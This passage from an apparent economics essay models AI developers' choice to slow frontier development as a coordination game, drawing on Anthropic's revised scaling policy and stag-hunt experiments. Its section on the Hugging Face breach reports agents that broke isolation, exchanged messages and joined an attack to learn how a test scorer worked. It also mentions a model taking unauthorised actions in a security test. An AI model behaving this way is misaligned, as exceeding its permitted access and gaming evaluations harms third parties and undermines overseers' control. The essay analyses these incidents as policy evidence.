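The threshold depends only on the product of the catastrophe's probability and severity. A developer that uses the lowest survey estimate, 5%, and counts a loss of five times its own value gets the same threshold as one that puts the probability at 25% and counts only the loss of its own value.

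A developer should also subtract the risk that would remain if everybody slowed. The base example sets that risk at zero, but a slowdown of limited length leaves much of the risk in place. In Gan's 75% scenario, a common rule that may delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months lowers the risk to 47%, so the formula should use the 28-percentage-point reduction. Three developers with a *D* of 100 would each expect a benefit of 28/3 = 9.3 points, less than the average private cost of 12 in the base example. They would keep racing at a 75% risk of losing everything unless each counted the catastrophe as at least 1.3 times its own value. A longer slowdown would remove more risk but also cost more.

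### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

The value of slowing alone depends on *p*₁, and Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 largely because of its view of that value. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards the company needed at each level of AI capability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 removed that promise. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

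Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company will keep its existing safeguards, but it will adopt some stronger ones, such as protecting its models from theft by hostile states, only if other companies do too or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic (2026), the post announcing the change, gives further reasons for it. The company's tests could no longer show that a model's biological risks were low, but they couldn't show that the risks were high either, so the case for asking other companies to act was weak. A RAND report described the most demanding security standard as "currently not possible".

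The old promise resembled a plan to slow down above some level whatever other developers did, while the new policy resembles a plan to slow down if they do. In the global game, one developer known to follow the first plan can be enough to rule out the equilibrium in which everybody always races, so dropping the promise could mean losing more than Anthropic's own pause. It is doubtful that rivals had relied on the promise much. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second extended this to cases where a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought an actual pause unlikely.

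They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached the next capability level, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Developers estimating θ or *p*₂ will tend to estimate low if they are penalized for high estimates. The new policy replaces the promise of safeguards or a pause with regular public reports on risk. A company can now report that the danger is high and carry on, which makes it easier to be honest but also makes the report a weaker warning.

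If stopping helps nobody, as Kaplan's remark implies, the risk is the same whether one developer races or two, and no value of *D* makes slowing alone worthwhile. Anthropic argues further that less responsible developers would take the lead and that it would lose its ability to do safety research. If so, a rival racing alone might be more dangerous than both racing together. Suppose that at θ = 7 the risk is 24% if both race, 12% if Anthropic races alone and 26% if the rival does, with all three growing in proportion to θ − 1. The threshold then rises from 7 to 15.4, and Anthropic would never slow alone. This belief affects the threshold more than any other assumption about *p*₁ considered so far, and it is hard to test because every developer can think of itself as the careful one.

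Anthropic repeated the argument in June, when it called for a way to slow frontier development together. According to Quartz, it wrote that a pause by a single laboratory would only change who leads, and that whoever continued "could inherit the lead". Yet *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic was therefore willing to slow down, despite Kaplan's reason, when the danger came from its own systems.

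### What a lone slowdown can achieve

The simplest reply to Kaplan is that a developer that stops is one fewer source of accidents. Gan calculates how much this would achieve if one of three laboratories slowed:

| The lone slower's research share, down from 50% | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three do the same | Share of the joint reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
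| 0.06% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

One laboratory slowing down alone achieves a little less than a third of what three achieve together. This result largely follows from the assumption that each laboratory creates a third of the hazard. In the last row, about 14 of the 18 points come from the slowing laboratory's own restraint. The other four arise because its rivals, facing a weaker competitor, cut their research share from 50% to 35%. Gan finds that rivals could respond to slight restraint by speeding up if the prize for winning were smaller.

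In the base example, cutting risk by 18 percentage points is worth 18 to a developer with a *D* of 100, while slowing alone has a private cost of 16. A near-complete halt is therefore barely worthwhile even in a scenario with a 75% chance of disaster, and the true cost of such a long halt would surely exceed 16. If the initial risk were 10% and a lone slowdown removed 27% of it, *D* would have to be about 600 to justify the same private cost.

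How much one developer's restraint reduces risk also depends on the kind of danger. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones describes two worst cases, one in which somebody uses AI to make a weapon such as an engineered virus and another in which AI itself wipes people out. If the danger is misuse, an attacker can turn to whichever developer has the weakest safeguards, so restraint by a careful company removes little risk. Gan's assumption fits better when the danger is an accident in which a company loses control of its own system.

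A second reply is that slowing gives a developer more time for safety work. In Gan's model, if safety knowledge didn't grow, slowing would raise the risk at every research share, because a laboratory would spend longer at each dangerous level without learning anything. The benefit therefore depends on how the developer uses the extra time and whether its rivals can use what it learns. A developer that published its safety findings could lower the risk from the laboratories still racing. Gan's figures for a lone slowdown don't include this effect.

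Safety work doesn't always require a slowdown. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single developer that moves computing power from customers to safety research and keeps capability research at full speed. In the model, customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder scenario. A company with rivals would still lose market position by taking that capacity from customers.

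Developers may also respond to greater safety by going faster. When laboratories in Gan's racing model must each spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Similarly, if safety work in the base example halved the risk that each unit of acceleration adds, θ* would rise from 7 to 13, and developers at the threshold would accept the same 24% risk as before.

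The reply that changes the threshold most is that a lone slowdown sets an example. The threshold of 7 applies when developers choose without seeing each other's choice. If one moves first and the other can see it, the threshold for going first falls to 5, because above θ = 5 the second developer's best response to a slowing rival is to slow too. Going first can be worthwhile even if the rival might not follow. At θ = 7, slowing while the rival races lowers a developer's payoff by 4 points, and the rival following would then raise it by 26, so a chance of about 15% or more of persuading the rival is enough.

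Slowing down first works only if the rival can verify the slowdown, expects it to last, and responds before the first developer has lost much. Anthropic argued in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Fudenberg and Koh find that a safe pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a time, because a firm that abandons that pace can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The outside evaluators Anthropic has let in could help with verification.

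Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that it took the risks seriously, and could have spurred others to act. A pause is more convincing than a report because the company gives something up. But if the evidence of danger is as ambiguous as Anthropic says, other companies might take a pause for a false alarm or a commercial setback. The pauses of August 2026 aren't clear evidence that one company's pause spurs others. OpenAI announced one and Anthropic disclosed its own about two weeks later, but both followed incidents with the company's own models, so neither was necessarily responding to the other.

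### The Hugging Face breach as a loss to the racer

The Hugging Face break-in that led to OpenAI's August pause took place in July 2026. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. According to Nolan, Redwood Research, a safety organisation that OpenAI brought in to investigate, also concluded that the agents were seeking higher scores and not pursuing a longer-term scheme.

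OpenAI, the company that had been racing, bore most of the cost. It paused training for two weeks, spent more on computing for monitoring, and built a system that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and halts the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). Hugging Face was also harmed, but unless OpenAI compensated it, that harm never entered OpenAI's payoffs.

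The size of the loss is uncertain. If OpenAI lost two weeks of its lead to the pause, the loss is 1.25 points using the worked example's inputs for lost market position. Monitoring, engineering work and legal costs might bring it to 2. The threshold depends on the loss a developer expects before anything goes wrong. If racing adds an even chance of an incident of this size, the expected private loss is 1 point and θ* falls from 7 to 6.5. The loss from an incident would have to be 6 points, three times as large, to lower the threshold to 5.5.

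Some of the harm spread to the rest of the industry. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development, and Nolan reports that the wave of rogue-agent incidents prompted it. The breach also gave every developer the same evidence about how AI systems can escape control. If it persuaded them all that each unit of acceleration adds 5 points of risk to a joint race instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 5.8, a larger change than the private loss produces. But agents that cheat on a test are weak evidence about systems that might try to disempower people, so a developer could also have read the reports without changing its estimate.

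Tan predicts that such "warning shots" won't deter a race, since the winner's prize remains intact. The summer's events only partly fit that prediction. Two leading companies paused some of their work, which a strict reading of the prediction rules out, but both pauses were temporary and both companies kept developing new models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify, and that companies had not yet used the extra time for serious preventive controls.

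## Checking the prediction against laboratory experiments

The threshold θ* describes what rational developers would do. Economists have tested whether people behave this way since the early 1990s, mostly with students who choose between two actions at a computer and earn $40 or less. These experiments can test two parts of the prediction. People should cooperate less when it costs more to be the only one cooperating, and they should switch actions at about the point where the joint gain equals the payoff gap.

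### Stag hunts with a varying cost of being alone

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, directly varied the cost of being alone. In their experiment, 70 Brown University students played 16 stag hunts at once, with a new partner in each of 15 rounds. Hunting stag corresponds to slowing, and hunting hare to racing. In every game, two stag hunters got 90 points each and two hare hunters got 60 each, so the gain from hunting stag together was always 30 points per player. A lone stag hunter got 10, 20, 30 or 40 points, and the partner who hunted hare got 25, 45, 65 or 85. One randomly chosen game in one round determined each student's pay, at $35 per 100 points.

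The table gives the percentage of students who hunted stag in the last round. Bold marks the games in which stag is risk-dominant, which are those with a payoff gap below 30.

| Hare hunter's payoff if the other hunts stag | Lone stag hunter gets 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | **97** | **96** | **91** | **57** |
| 45 | **96** | **80** | **40** | 19 |
| 65 | **84** | 36 | 20 | 10 |
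| 85 | 50 | 21 | 11 | 9 |

The share of students who hunted stag falls along every row as the lone hunter's payoff falls. In the second row, cutting that payoff from 40 points to 10 reduced the share from 96% to 19%, although a successful joint hunt still earned 90. Risk dominance predicts what most students did in 14 of the 16 games. In one of the other two, only 40% chose stag although it was risk-dominant, and in the other, half chose stag although it was not.

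Risk dominance is a weaker guide to what any one group will do. In the game where the lone stag hunter got 10 and the hare hunter 25, more than 90% of one group ended up hunting stag, compared with less than 20% of another. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021), in the journal version of the paper, conclude that risk dominance leaves large differences in behaviour unexplained. The students' attitudes to risk don't seem to explain these differences. Another 70 students played the same games for lottery tickets, a method meant to make people indifferent to risk, and behaved almost identically to the earlier students.

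The formula for two developers depends only on the payoff gap, so it gives equal weight to a point that the lone slower loses and a point that the lone racer gains. The students did not weigh them equally. With a payoff gap of 25, 84% hunted stag when the lone hunter got 40 and the hare hunter 65, but only 40% did when the two payoffs were 20 and 45. Six payoff gaps occur twice in the table, and each time fewer students hunted stag in the game where the lone hunter got less. If developers react the same way, lost market position and investor pressure will discourage slowing more than an equally large gain for the lone racer would, and θ* will understate the effect of these losses.

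The older evidence does not support this asymmetry. Dal Bó and colleagues also reanalysed eight earlier stag-hunt experiments with 970 participants and found that a change in what a hunter loses by deserting a partner who hunts stag had the larger effect. But in some of those games, the loss from hunting stag alone was up to nine times the joint gain, and one more unit of loss probably matters less at that level. The comparison within the 16 games is cleaner because the same students played all of them.

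Two of the earlier experiments varied payoffs less systematically. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) had 192 people each play one of three stag hunts for 75 rounds, in groups of eight with random partners. Schmidt, Shupp, Walker and Ostrom (2003) had 160 people each play one of four versions for eight rounds and never paired the same two people twice. In the next table, the second column gives the payoff gap divided by the joint gain, and the third gives how likely the other player must be to hunt stag before it is worth joining. Two of Schmidt and colleagues' four versions share a row because their relative payoffs were the same.

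| Experiment | Payoff gap ÷ joint gain | Chance needed | Hunted stag, round 1 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battalio and colleagues | 1.3 | 80% | 75% | 71% |
| Battalio and colleagues | 1.6 | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Battalio and colleagues | 7 | 80% | 53% | 31% |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 1 | 50% | 69% | 90% |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 2 | 75% | 47% | 20% |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 3 | 75% | 60% | 56% |

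The percentages in the first, fourth and sixth rows also include people from other experiments with the same relative payoffs, and in the last row those people are the majority.

In the games that Battalio and colleagues used, hunting stag always required 80% confidence that the other player would too, yet participants gave it up more often as the payoff gap grew relative to the joint gain. The last two rows show the opposite pattern, perhaps because the final one mixes three experiments with different procedures. The fourth row most closely matches the developers' game at its threshold of 7, where the payoff gap and the joint gain are both 22. Neither action is risk-dominant there, but nine in ten of that row's participants were hunting stag by round 8. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that people chose the payoff-dominant action "more often than not".

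The number of games on the screen also affected the results. When Dal Bó and colleagues gave 134 other students one game each, those students cooperated more than students who saw the same game among 16. Cooperation reached high levels even in the game with payoffs of 20 and 65, where hare is risk-dominant. Students facing 16 games seem to have carried expectations from one game to another, since in the first round they hunted stag more often in games surrounded by others that favoured stag. A developer's decision to slow down may similarly depend on its other dealings with the same rivals, which a payoff table for one decision leaves out.

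*Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports an experiment in which only half of the participants chose the action that both payoff dominance and risk dominance favoured. It proposes a modified form of risk dominance as the explanation. The result is less surprising beside the 16-game table, where between 40% and 97% of the students chose stag in the eight games in which it was both payoff- and risk-dominant. In the developers' game, slowing is also payoff- and risk-dominant when θ is above 7, so a developer should not assume that its rival will slow just because the model predicts it.

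### Thresholds when players have private estimates

Players in those stag hunts knew the payoffs exactly. *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001) reports the best-known test with private estimates. In it, 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona played in groups of 15. In each decision, a student could take a sure payoff of 20 or 50 points, or choose a risky action that paid *Y* points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. *Y* was a random number between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer people were needed. This is the critical-mass game described earlier for several developers. The sure payoff corresponds to what a developer loses by joining an attempt that fails.

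In some groups, every student saw *Y*. In the others, each student saw only a private estimate within 10 points of *Y*. All the students made ten decisions in each of 16 rounds and learned the results after every round. The sure payoff changed halfway through.

The researchers did not tell the students to use a threshold, but about 92% of the decision patterns fitted one, with students choosing the sure payoff below some value of *Y* and the risky action above it. The table compares the levels at which groups began to succeed with the predictions. The lowest sensible threshold is the sure payoff itself, because below it the risky action pays less even when it succeeds.

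| Sure payoff | People needed at *Y* = 50 | Lowest sensible threshold | Global-game prediction | Observed, private estimates | Observed, everybody sees *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 of 15 | 20 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 8 of 15 | 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 5 of 15 | 50 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50 | 8 of 15 | 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

Raising the sure payoff from 20 to 50 raised the threshold in every case, as the theory predicts. This is weak support by itself, since even students who ignored the risk of failing would want a *Y* above 50 before giving up a sure 50. Changing the number of people needed is a sharper test, because students who assumed that everybody would cooperate would ignore that number. Requiring more people raised the threshold in all four comparisons. With private estimates, it rose by about 15 points when the sure payoff was 20, against a predicted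 9.5, and by only 2 when the sure payoff was 50, against a predicted 5. These increases are rough estimates, since the groups needing fewer people included only two sessions for each kind of information.

The students cooperated more readily than the theory predicts, especially when the sure payoff was high. With a sure payoff of 50 points and eight people needed, the private-estimate groups switched at 54.7, less than a third of the way from the lowest sensible threshold to the predicted one. Across the four rows, the switching points ranged from about a quarter of the way to slightly beyond the prediction. In the developers' base example, a joint slowdown is an equilibrium from θ = 5 and the predicted threshold is 7, so developers who behaved like these students would start to slow at a θ between 5.5 and 7.2. This assumes that the same proportions carry over to a different game, which nobody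 has tested.

When everybody knew *Y*, the students quickly settled on stable thresholds, even though theory allows several equilibria in that case and some economists had feared that public information would make attacks on a currency unpredictable. The thresholds were about 2.5 points lower than with private estimates. *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, the version of the study published in 2004, concludes that behaviour was about as predictable under either kind of information. A precise public measurement of acceleration could therefore confuse developers less than the theory suggests, and might make them somewhat readier to slow. But every student saw the exact number, whereas a report like METR's gives a range that companies can interpret differently.

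Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007) ran a two-player version in which the state could take only a few values. As Heinemann and colleagues summarise an earlier draft, behaviour did not differ significantly between public and private information, and people converged on the global-game prediction in both cases. This is weaker support than it seems, because the predicted action also had the best worst-case result, so very cautious people would have chosen it without reasoning about their partners' beliefs.

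A later experiment by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), reported in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, measured people's uncertainty about one another. They found each person's *certainty equivalent*, the sure payment that the person values as highly as taking the chance, for three coordination games and a lottery. From these amounts they estimated the probability that a group would succeed, then worked out the best choice for somebody facing such a group. That choice was close to the global-game solution.

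This suggests that θ* may be better as advice than as a forecast. People do not all switch at the predicted point, but one developer facing rivals who behave like the participants would lose little by using θ*. Heinemann and colleagues also report that most participants overestimated the probability of success when it required many people to cooperate. A company that hopes for an industry-wide pause may make the same mistake.

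### How the quality of the estimates matters

The experiment that fits the theory worst concerns the precision of private estimates. Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, recruited 202 students at New York University. In their main design, each student played 50 rounds with the same partner. A student could do nothing and get 0, or pay 18 tokens for a risky action. The action returned θ tokens, a random payoff with a mean of 50, if the partner also took it or if θ was at least 100. Otherwise the student lost the 18 tokens. Acting together was worthwhile when θ was above 18, and the risk-dominant threshold was 36.

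The researchers varied the standard deviation of the errors in the students' estimates of θ. They ran all the versions with errors twice, the second time also asking students what they thought θ was and how likely their partner was to act. The thresholds, estimated from the last 25 rounds, were:

| Standard deviation of the errors | Predicted | Observed | Observed when students also stated their beliefs |
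|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | several equilibria | 22.1 | not run |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

Theory predicts a lower threshold for poor estimates in this game because a student with little information should rely on the average θ of 50, which is well above the cost. Instead, the students were most willing to act when their estimates were precise. When the estimates had no errors at all, more than three-quarters of the students acted whenever acting together was worthwhile. Students with precise estimates earned an average of 34.5 tokens a round, compared with 23.6 if they had followed the theory.

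The students' stated beliefs help to explain why. They judged θ fairly accurately, but they were too confident that a partner would act when the estimates were precise and not confident enough when the estimates were imprecise. Szkup and Trevino call this bias a sentiment and suggest that people treat uncertainty about the facts as uncertainty about other people. None of the standard models of imperfect reasoning they considered could explain the whole pattern without strong assumptions.

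AI developers have poor estimates of acceleration. If they react like these students, each will underestimate its rivals' readiness to slow, and slowdowns will start later than the formula predicts. Better measurement could then make a slowdown start sooner, even if the average estimate stayed the same. The formula for θ* does not predict this effect.

*Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (Szkup and Trevino, 2025) is a more recent experiment by the same economists. Participants bought more information than they needed whether or not their result depended on another person's choice, but they gave their private information too much weight only when it did. A developer that trusted its own benchmarks too much would react too little to the evidence in public reports about its rivals' likely estimates.

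### The effect of past play

Groups playing the same game often settle on different outcomes, partly because of their histories. In the Heinemann experiment, students who played with a sure payoff of 20 after first playing with one of 50 used thresholds about 5 points lower than students who started at 20. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people often stick to familiar numbers. They suggest that students who had seen their group cooperate at values only slightly above the sure payoff trusted the group to do so again.

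Group size affects how much past cooperation people need to reach the best equilibrium. Two papers by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, which Heinemann and colleagues discuss, found that pairs reached it even under unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 did so only after cooperating successfully in another version of the game. A group of four or five AI developers falls between these sizes. A small joint pause that worked could make a larger one easier later, so it might be worth more than the small amount of risk it removes.

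Histories that arise naturally can make this effect look larger than it is, because a group that cooperates early may simply contain people who would have kept cooperating whatever happened at first. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* describes a stag-hunt experiment that assigned histories at random to remove this problem. Past play still mattered, but its effect was smaller than with naturally arising histories, and some of the difference came from people's attitudes to risk. Similarly, if the companies that paused in 2026 pause again, their earlier pauses may have built trust, or they may just be more cautious than their rivals.

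### What carries over to AI developers

Players cooperate less when they lose more by cooperating alone, and this is the finding most likely to apply to companies. It appears in games with different payoffs and instructions and among students in several countries, and the reason for it is simple enough to apply to a board of directors too. The size of the response is less certain. In the 16-game experiment, students reacted nearly three times as strongly to the lone hunter's loss in round 15 as in round 1. AI developers have faced this choice only a few times and have never seen the result of a joint slowdown, so the first-round figures probably describe them better. In the 45-point row, cutting the lone hunter's payoff from 40 to 10 lowered stag hunting from 84% to 43% in the first round. A developer that reduced its own loss from slowing alone might therefore see a smaller change in its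 rivals' behaviour than the threshold formula implies.

Students risking $35 may choose differently from executives risking billions, and none of these experiments compares the two. In the lottery-ticket experiment, attitudes to risk made no difference, a result that is particularly hard to extend to a decision that could ruin a company. In the certainty-equivalent experiment, choices varied with age, aversion to risk and appetite for new experiences, so the personalities of the few people who make the final decision at each AI company might matter as well.

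Students could also see on the screen how many points they would lose by being alone, while a developer can only guess how much market position it would lose and how much pressure it would face from investors, and has to guess the same for its rivals. But students in most of these experiments could not talk to each other, whereas AI companies make public statements, hire each other's staff and share outside evaluators. The first difference probably makes slowing down harder for companies and the second probably makes it easier, but the experiments don't measure either effect.

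The experiments include no investors. An experimenter can subtract points to represent investor pressure, but students don't have to justify their choices to anyone. A chief executive who slows down alone may lose their job, even if slowing was right for the company, and so may be more reluctant to slow down than a student with the same payoffs.

The experiments' largest omission is a shared catastrophe, because *D* affects the threshold more than any other quantity in the base example. In two rows of the 16-game table, a hare hunter gained from the other person's restraint, as a racing developer does, but no student faced a small chance of losing everything because of somebody else's choice. The two AI-race experiments of 2026 described earlier include a disaster, but a company's disaster wipes out only its own winnings. A direct test would be easy to design. If anybody raced, the experimenter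 would draw a random number to decide whether the whole group lost its earnings. The chance of that loss would rise with a state that each person observed with some error.
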